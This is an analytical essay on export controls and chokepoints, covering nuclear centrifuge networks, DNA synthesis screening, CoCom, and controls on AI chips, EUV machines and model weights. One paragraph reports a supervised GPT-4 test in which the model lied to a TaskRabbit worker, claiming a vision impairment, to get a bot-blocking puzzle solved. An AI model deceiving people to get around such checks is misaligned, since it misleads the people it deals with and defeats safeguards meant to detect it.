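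The funder Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030 give some idea of how far the industry has to go. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) want more than 80 per cent of providers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want companies and governments not to publish details that would show a malicious buyer where to go. This is sensible, but outsiders will find it harder to judge how well screening works.

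American rules on buying synthetic DNA apply only to federally funded research, and a terrorist group is unlikely to have a federal grant. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the framework required recipients of federal research money to buy from providers that screen orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace it. The resulting policy again applies to federally funded science, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls for Congress to extend the requirement.

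A Senate bill introduced in January 2026 would make providers screen all their orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. California has considered a similar requirement. In June, scientists, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in a letter reported in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

DNA companies have asked for mandatory screening rules, unlike Emerson for its inverters or Nvidia for its chips. Screening costs money and sometimes means turning away an order, which a less careful competitor can then accept. A legal requirement would remove that competitor's advantage. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, supports mandatory rules but lists regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, among the risks. She adds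 that Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have their own efforts, and that foreign companies might adopt American standards to keep selling to American customers. Britain did not have this kind of leverage over inverters in 1978.

### Laboratories and workers for hire

Contract laboratories carry out experiments for customers, and drug companies use them routinely. There is little public evidence on how carefully they check customers or whether anyone has tried to use one to make a weapon. Their staff should be better able to recognize weapons work than the Malaysian machinists who made centrifuge parts for Libya, because a biologist usually has to know what an organism is to handle it safely. But screening rules for DNA orders do not automatically apply to contract laboratories.

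An automated laboratory replaces some of the staff with robots. In Liu and colleagues' *ABC-Bench*, OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote instructions for a robot that moves small amounts of liquid, and in three experiments the robot assembled DNA with the expected sequences. The robot supplied the skill needed to measure and mix. But *ABC-Bench* tested only single procedures, and the robot doesn't obtain its own materials or decide what to do when a later experiment fails.

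AI agents, which are models that can take actions as well as answer questions, might also hire people for work they can't do themselves. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 described an early demonstration in which testers had the model ask a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. The model told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and a researcher operated the website on its behalf. This showed that a model could write a persuasive request and lie to get help, but the task was trivial and the test was supervised. There seems to be no public case of an AI agent hiring someone for work on a biological weapon.

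If AI agents become reliable at hiring people, they could do some of what B. S. A. Tahir did for Libya. The worker they hire would still need the skill and a laboratory to use it in. Hiring a stranger to solve a puzzle is easy because anyone can solve it and nobody has reason to object.

### What is hard to hire out without notice

Aum had enough money to order microbes from a legitimate supplier but was afraid of leaving a trail. A supplier can therefore discourage a dangerous purchase just by keeping good records. Although DNA alone is not a weapon, synthetic DNA gives buyers another possible source, so gaps in screening matter.

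Skilled help with the most dangerous work is also hard to buy secretly. The Tinners knew what they were making for Libya and eventually informed the CIA. A biologist hired for a weapons project could also inform the authorities, and would have a stronger reason to, since the work could kill people nearby. The group could hide the project's purpose from the biologist only for tasks that look harmless by themselves, and somebody in the group would then have to understand how those tasks fit together.

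Fitting the stages together is probably the hardest job to hand over to an outsider. Ouagrham-Gormley notes that goods from different sources may be incompatible, which forces a secret programme to do more research and exposes gaps in what its people know. An AI model might help a group work through such problems, and suppliers would see nothing of it because it would happen in conversation. But the group would still have to run experiments, probably for months, in a place with suitable equipment and enough safety precautions to keep its members alive.

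A long weapons project gives other people time to notice it, though they also have to act on what they see. In 1993 Aum sprayed its anthrax material from the roof of a building in a residential part of Tokyo. Neighbours complained about the smell and the police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack, almost two years later.

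## What the cases have in common, where they differ, and which controls worked

The buyers in these cases took from a few weeks to twenty years to get something working, and several never did. Times in the table are counted from the deal that began each buyer's main effort.

| Buyer | What it lacked | What it obtained | Time to working output | Result | What exposed or stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
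| Pakistan | Industry able to make centrifuge parts | Parts for a stolen design | About 6 years to a finished centrifuge design | Weapons material in quantity | A British manufacturer reported an order; refusals only caused delay |
| Iraq (centrifuges) | A good design and skilled makers | German experts, drawings, machine tools | About 2 years to single machines; no plant | No bomb | Embargo and war, 1990–91 |
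| Libya | Nearly everything | Much of an enrichment plant | 5 to 7 years to one working machine; no plant | No enriched uranium | Informers, a ship search and a change of policy |
| Iran | A way to enrich uranium | Drawings and sample parts | 12 years to a working centrifuge, 20 to a large plant | Makes its own centrifuges | Public revelation in 2002; later sabotage and bombing |
| North Korea | A second route to bomb material | Training, sample machines, aluminium tube | At most 17 years to a large plant | Growing enrichment capacity | Tube orders exposed it; nothing stopped it |
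| Russia | Long-range attack drones | Kits, blueprints, software, training | 5 months | Thousands of drones a month | Wreckage and leaked files; sanctions did not stop it |
| Chinese AI developers | Advanced chips | Smuggled servers | Weeks | Perhaps a tenth of new training capacity in 2024 | Prosecutions, which caught only some sellers |
| China's EUV project | Machines to print advanced chips | Former ASML staff, second-hand parts | No chips yet | A prototype that generates the light | Press reports; work continues |
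| Aum Shinrikyo (biological) | A dangerous microbe and the skill to use it | Equipment and a weakened strain | Never | No known victims | Police, after the 1995 sarin attack |

Buyers got results fastest when they obtained a finished product they already knew how to use, or when a government opened its factories to them. Buyers who received drawings and samples needed years. A refused licence did not end the effort by itself in any of these cases. The networks were usually exposed when somebody recognised an order or when someone talked.

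### Whether outside help speeds a weapons programme

A handful of cases can't show whether help makes a difference, because nobody knows how each programme would have gone without it. In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) tried to answer this question statistically. He listed the states that received "sensitive nuclear assistance" from a capable nuclear state between 1945 and 2000. He defined this as help with designing or building a weapon, a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or help with a plant that could make such material. He required at least two sources for each case and found twelve recipients, starting with China in 1958 and ending with Libya and North Korea in 1997.

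Kroenig then fitted a Cox proportional-hazards model to 5,901 country-years from 156 countries. The hazard is the chance that a state without nuclear weapons acquires them in a given year, and the model estimates how much each factor multiplies it. With income, industry, rivalries, alliances, type of government and openness to trade held constant, assistance raised the hazard by 711 per cent, to about eight times what it was without assistance. Among the 18 states that had weapons programmes, it raised the hazard by 338 per cent. When he matched recipients with the most similar non-recipients, the recipients' hazard was about thirteen times as high.

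States acquire nuclear weapons so rarely that eight times the usual hazard is still only around one per cent a year. The estimate is also imprecise. Kroenig's published coefficient and standard error imply a 95 per cent interval from a little over twice the usual hazard to about 28 times. Nine states acquired the bomb in the period he studied, and only China, Israel and Pakistan had received this kind of help. The result remained statistically significant when he removed any one of these three, but not when he removed two.

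Domestic industry had a larger effect than foreign help. A state that made its own steel and could generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity had about thirty times the hazard of acquiring a bomb as a similar state without this capacity. Help with ordinary research and power reactors seemed, if anything, to make a bomb less likely. Kroenig suggests that states may have accepted civilian technology in exchange for giving up the weapon, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) intended.

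His study is much less informative about buying from private companies. Kroenig doesn't count Khan's orders from German and Swiss firms, or Stemmler and Schaab's work for Iraq, as assistance. He counts Pakistan as a recipient from 1974 because of the reprocessing plant that France never finished. He does include the Khan network's sales, because he considers them Pakistani state policy, a view that Clary disputes. But none of Khan's three main customers had a bomb by 2000, so those sales didn't contribute to the large effect, which came from cases such as Israel, where French engineers built the plant.

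Montgomery argued in his 2013 chapter *Stop Helping Me* that help can hinder a weakly organised programme. Pakistan's switch to Khan's harder design is one example. He also cites research on personal dictatorships, in which one ruler controls the institutions that should supervise a programme. Non-military governments of this kind seem to seek nuclear weapons more often than other governments but succeed less often.

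Kemp's survey suggests that many buyers may not have needed help. He told MIT News that he studied 21 centrifuge programmes and that the research included interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his finding that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with "only a minimum of technical and human resources". Jenkins writes in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that 13 of the 20 states that built enrichment facilities had no outside help. The two counts probably measure different things, since a small programme can still have a foreign supplier.

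*Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* quotes Kemp's 2014 estimate that a plant able to make enough uranium for one bomb a year might cost as little as $20 million, a fifth of the usual press figure for Libya's order. A single diesel generator could power such a plant. Libya would have got more for its money by hiring teachers and building workshops, but it would also have needed a government that could manage them.

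### How the choice of buyers affects the evidence

Kroenig found that help had a large positive effect and Montgomery found a disappointing one, but the same underlying benefit could produce both results. In an invented example, a well-organised state has a 60 per cent chance of completing a programme alone and 70 per cent with help, while a badly organised state has 5 per cent alone and 15 per cent with help. Help adds ten percentage points in both cases.

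If eight out of ten buyers are badly organised, their overall success rate is

0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.26.

If eight out of ten of the states that go it alone are well organised, their rate is

0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.49.

The buyers do much worse, which could be mistaken for evidence that buying hurt them. If suppliers instead choose whom to help and prefer capable states, the proportions are reversed. Recipients then succeed 59 per cent of the time and everyone else 16 per cent, so help appears to add 43 percentage points, more than four times its real effect.

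Governments seem to have picked capable states. In Kroenig's data, about three quarters of the country-years with assistance belonged to states above his industrial threshold, compared with less than a quarter of those without it. Recipients were also far more likely to have a long-standing rival. Kroenig adjusted for both differences, but he had no measure of how well a state ran its laboratories or how badly its leaders wanted a bomb. Suppliers might have known both and chosen recipients accordingly, in which case some of the eightfold effect came from the recipients' own ability and motivation rather than the help.

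The Khan network chose its customers differently from governments, selling to states that could pay and that nobody else would supply, such as Libya. This selection probably makes illicit purchases look less useful than they are, just as selection makes government help look more useful than it is.

Kemp's figures have a selection problem too, because a country is more likely to try building a centrifuge alone if it already has good workshops. His survey includes some failures, but it may miss attempts that governments abandoned before anyone noticed.

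Help probably speeds up a programme when the supplier sends people and the buyer has an organisation that can learn from them. Israel had both. Pakistan had Chinese experts for the weapon design, and Iraq had a centrifuge team that could use what Stemmler brought. Sending parts to a weak programme without anyone to teach it can result in little progress.

### Whether the Khan network slowed proliferation

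Montgomery goes further and calls the spread of Khan's centrifuges a net success for efforts to stop proliferation, because the design was difficult and other governments learned from the network. American and British intelligence knew by 2000 that Khan was supplying Libya, and they had penetrated the network deeply enough to follow parts from the factory to the ship BBC China. Early warning also let governments negotiate while the programmes were still small.

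The argument fits Libya well, which wasted eight years and then gave up its equipment. It is less certain for Iran, where a tiny staff may have caused more of the delay than the design did. By the end of those slow years, Iran could also make its own centrifuges.

North Korea is the hardest case for Montgomery because it built a large enrichment plant. He replies that its first bomb used plutonium and that governments could have made better use of the aluminium-tube orders. But he accepts that enrichment has "no doubt" added to North Korea's stockpile, and the number of bombs matters to its neighbours as well as the date of the first one. A missed opportunity to intervene is also a weak reason to count the sale as a success.

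Montgomery's conclusion therefore depends on the date at which the outcomes are judged. In 2004, with Khan under house arrest, Libya disarmed and Iran's enrichment suspended, the network looked like a failure for its customers. Since then, Iran has accumulated uranium enriched close to weapons grade and North Korea has built more enrichment halls. The network probably did delay some programmes, but Iran and North Korea eventually learned to do without it.

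### The controls that followed each failure

American officials worried about centrifuge exports before anyone had smuggled one. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* describes advice from Atomic Energy Commission staff in 1960. They recommended keeping designs secret, but secrecy could protect only the latest advances, so they also recommended safeguards on exported machines. The commission's director of classification feared that China might one day buy a centrifuge on the open market. According to the National Security Archive, the commission's experts also thought that some countries would need foreign help and would struggle to hide a plant completely. Kemp thinks most states no longer face either obstacle.

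Governments have mostly strengthened nuclear controls after discovering that the old ones had failed. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting states responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose first guidelines appeared in 1978. Those guidelines left out dual-use goods such as inverters and machine tools.

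Inspectors uncovered the extent of Iraq's programme in 1991, and the following year the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed on a second list for dual-use goods. The new list included machine tools, maraging steel and frequency changers, all of which Pakistan or Iraq had bought. The United States and several European countries introduced catch-all controls in the early 1990s to cover goods outside the lists. The group added a catch-all provision to its guidelines in 2004, after the Khan network came to light.

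Seizing cargo at sea requires legal grounds. In December 2002, Spanish and American forces boarded a ship carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen but had to let it go because they had no legal grounds to keep the cargo. President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative in May 2003. Participating states agree to use their existing legal powers to search suspicious shipments and share information. American officials have cited the BBC China as a success for the initiative, though other officials said it was a separate operation.

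Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, requires every country to outlaw the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to non-state groups, and to control exports and transshipment of related goods. Before then, only states that had volunteered had a duty to control these exports. Khan's suppliers had done much of their work in places outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group, such as Malaysia and Dubai. Malaysia, whose laws had not covered the SCOPE factory's parts, passed a strategic trade law in 2010.

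The lists seem to have worked best against equipment with only a nuclear use, as Spector found. Catch-all rules depend on sellers who can recognise a suspicious order. Emerson's managing director could do this, but SCOPE's machinists could not. Resolution 1540 can make a country write a law, but a country with few trained customs officers may still catch very little.

All these rules depend on exporters accepting them. A state that has learned to make a weapon can sell it to another state under sanctions, as Iran did with its drones. More export paperwork in Germany or Japan would not have affected that sale.

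### What CoCom did to Soviet technology

From 1949 to 1994, the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan restricted sales of military and dual-use technology to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Lind and Mastanduno use CoCom's history to assess the American controls on China.

CoCom's history suggests that a short list of controlled goods tends to grow. CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its members agreed on a narrow set of militarily important goods. The United States later used controls to punish Soviet conduct in Afghanistan and Poland, and American officials moved from restricting products to restricting the know-how behind them. By the 1980s the Defense Department wanted to keep controls on personal computers that, in The Economist's words, "could be bought by anybody at a thousand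 different places". A longer list gives officials more goods to check and gives more companies a reason to object.

Soviet buyers also evaded CoCom's controls through dummy companies and third countries, and by the early 1980s the KGB had about a thousand officers collecting foreign technology. The US Defense Department calculated that Soviet acquisitions had reduced the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 years between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. In 1978, the official who ran the department's export controls estimated that the controls had contributed to a lead of two to five years. Both estimates need some caution because the department favoured strict controls, but they suggest that CoCom delayed the Soviet Union without cutting off its supply.

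Lind and Mastanduno blame the Soviet economy for wasting much of the technology it obtained. A factory manager who stopped production to install a new machine risked missing his quota. At one chemical plant, the managers made British suppliers rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it specified both hands and the number of turns. Copying a Western plant took so long that its technology was outdated by the time engineers finished.

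Disputes among the suppliers weakened CoCom further. The Japanese firm Toshiba Machine at first refused to sell the Soviets advanced milling machines, but agreed after learning that French companies were selling similar ones. The machines, together with Norwegian equipment from Kongsberg, helped a Leningrad shipyard make quieter submarine propellers. American attempts to impose rules on allied companies caused serious quarrels. Lind and Mastanduno expect worse quarrels over China because it is a far more important customer than the Soviet Union was, and because European and Asian governments disagree about how threatening it is.

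They also think China is much better at using foreign technology, and plenty of evidence supports that. Their suggestion that controls may be strengthening China is harder to accept. They quote an AI expert who estimated that a Chinese company might need 3,000 or more of Nvidia's weaker H800 chips to do the work of 1,000 H100s. A company that manages with three times as many chips has adapted, but it has also had to pay for the extra chips and electricity, which is roughly what a control meant to cause delay should achieve.

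### A test for a chokepoint

These histories suggest five conditions that a chokepoint should meet.

There should be few makers. Suppose that each supplier country has a 90 per cent chance of refusing a buyer and that they decide independently. With three suppliers, the chance that all refuse is

0.9³ ≈ 0.73,

while with twenty it is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12.

Toshiba's sale suggests that the real figures are worse, because one supplier's breach gives the others an excuse.

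Controls also work better when no simpler technology can do the same job. Acton writes in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* that the United States spent 27 years and more than $2 billion on laser enrichment before a government-created company dropped it in 1999. Controlling lasers does little to prevent a bomb while ordinary centrifuges can make the same material. Similarly, Huawei built its 5G base stations with older chips when it lost access to the newest ones.

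Controls are more likely to work if the buyer needs continuing supply or service, because they can then still have an effect after the first delivery. It also helps if orders are visible and hard to mistake for something else. North Korea's aluminium tubes were a good clue to a centrifuge programme, but American officials drew the same conclusion about tubes that Iraq had ordered before the 2003 invasion, and those were for rockets. Finally, it helps if having the product doesn't reveal how to make it. Pakistan could copy an inverter from a sample, but nobody can work out how to make an advanced chip just by owning one.

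| Good | Few makers | No simpler version will do | Needs continuing supply or service | Visible orders | Knowledge stays with the maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge parts | No, except for some special parts | No | Until the buyer makes its own | Sometimes | For some years |
| AI chips | Yes | Partly; more weak chips can replace fewer strong ones | Yes, to keep up with rivals | In bulk | Yes |
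| EUV machines | Yes, one | Partly; older machines can make some advanced chips | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model weights | Few for the best closed models | Partly; open models follow later | No | No | Not needed to run a copy |
| Synthetic DNA | No | Partly; other sources may exist | Only for new orders | Only to companies that screen | Yes; laboratory skill is separate |

EUV chipmaking machines come closest to being fully controllable. A customer can't hide an order for one, and ASML keeps some control after delivery because the machine needs spare parts and visits from the company's engineers. The main weakness is older equipment, which Lind and Mastanduno report China's SMIC used to make chips classed as 7 and 5 nanometres. Chinese companies also stockpiled older machines after Washington announced its controls and before allied governments had followed. Even when a product has only one maker,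 some machines can still get through if governments announce their rules at different times.

AI chips are fairly well suited to export controls, mainly because training a leading model takes so many of them. A few smuggled in a suitcase make little difference, and large orders leave records. But chips are small and keep working without their maker's help, so controls are more likely to limit China's total computing power than to keep any particular laboratory from getting enough.

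Controls on centrifuge parts fail because the 1960s machine is good enough to make material for a bomb. They can still slow a programme by making it solve each problem itself, and Kemp thinks they restrict access to high-performance centrifuges and to other routes to bomb material. 3D printing might let a state make some parts itself from digital files, but Montgomery points out that it would still have to order special metal powders, and those orders could reveal the programme, as orders for the tubes did.

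Controls on model weights fail once a copy gets out, because nobody can recall it. The developer's own security therefore matters more than any export control, and limits on chips are a second line of defence.

Synthetic DNA is better controlled by screening orders than by restricting supply. Many companies make it, and most orders are harmless, so cutting off supply would do great damage to medicine and research. Screening can stop a recognisable order or discourage a buyer who fears leaving a record, as Aum did. Because a buyer can go to a company that doesn't screen, uniform screening rules matter more here than tighter limits on what careful companies may sell.

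A chokepoint can also lose its value when a supplier uses it. Montgomery asks whether a buyer who is refused a product learns that it is worth making at home, and whether selling it might give the supplier more influence by keeping the buyer dependent. Selling also makes monitoring and sabotage easier. The argument for selling is serious for goods that need regular service, such as chipmaking machines, but much weaker for a design or a set of weights, because the customer may never need to come back.

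### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

A state needs a certain amount of fissile material for a bomb, and a bomb made with old centrifuges is as destructive as one made with new ones. AI has no agreed threshold like this. A company two years behind can still have a very useful model, and a company that is ahead has to keep buying chips to stay ahead. Delaying a nuclear programme can prevent a weapon altogether if the government changes its mind, as Libya's did, whereas delaying a rival's AI industry preserves a lead, which is worth having only if the leader uses it. CoCom also tried to preserve a lead, so it is a closer precedent for chip controls than the nuclear cases are.

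Centrifuge rotors also have few civilian customers, while chip sellers have thousands. Stricter checks on chips therefore impose costs on many more innocent buyers.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has supported nuclear controls since 1970. Jenkins notes that nearly every state outside the nuclear-armed holdouts has joined, and he counts only nine members known or suspected to have worked secretly on nuclear technology. He thinks the members see a shared benefit in keeping the treaty. Kemp wants governments to rely more on voluntary restraint and less on controlling technology. He points out that Italy and Sweden developed centrifuges but did not build weapons.

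No comparable agreement covers advanced chips or AI models. When Iran hid its enrichment work from inspectors, it broke obligations it had accepted, and other governments could refer it to the Security Council. A Chinese company that buys smuggled chips evades an American rule that the Chinese government opposes.
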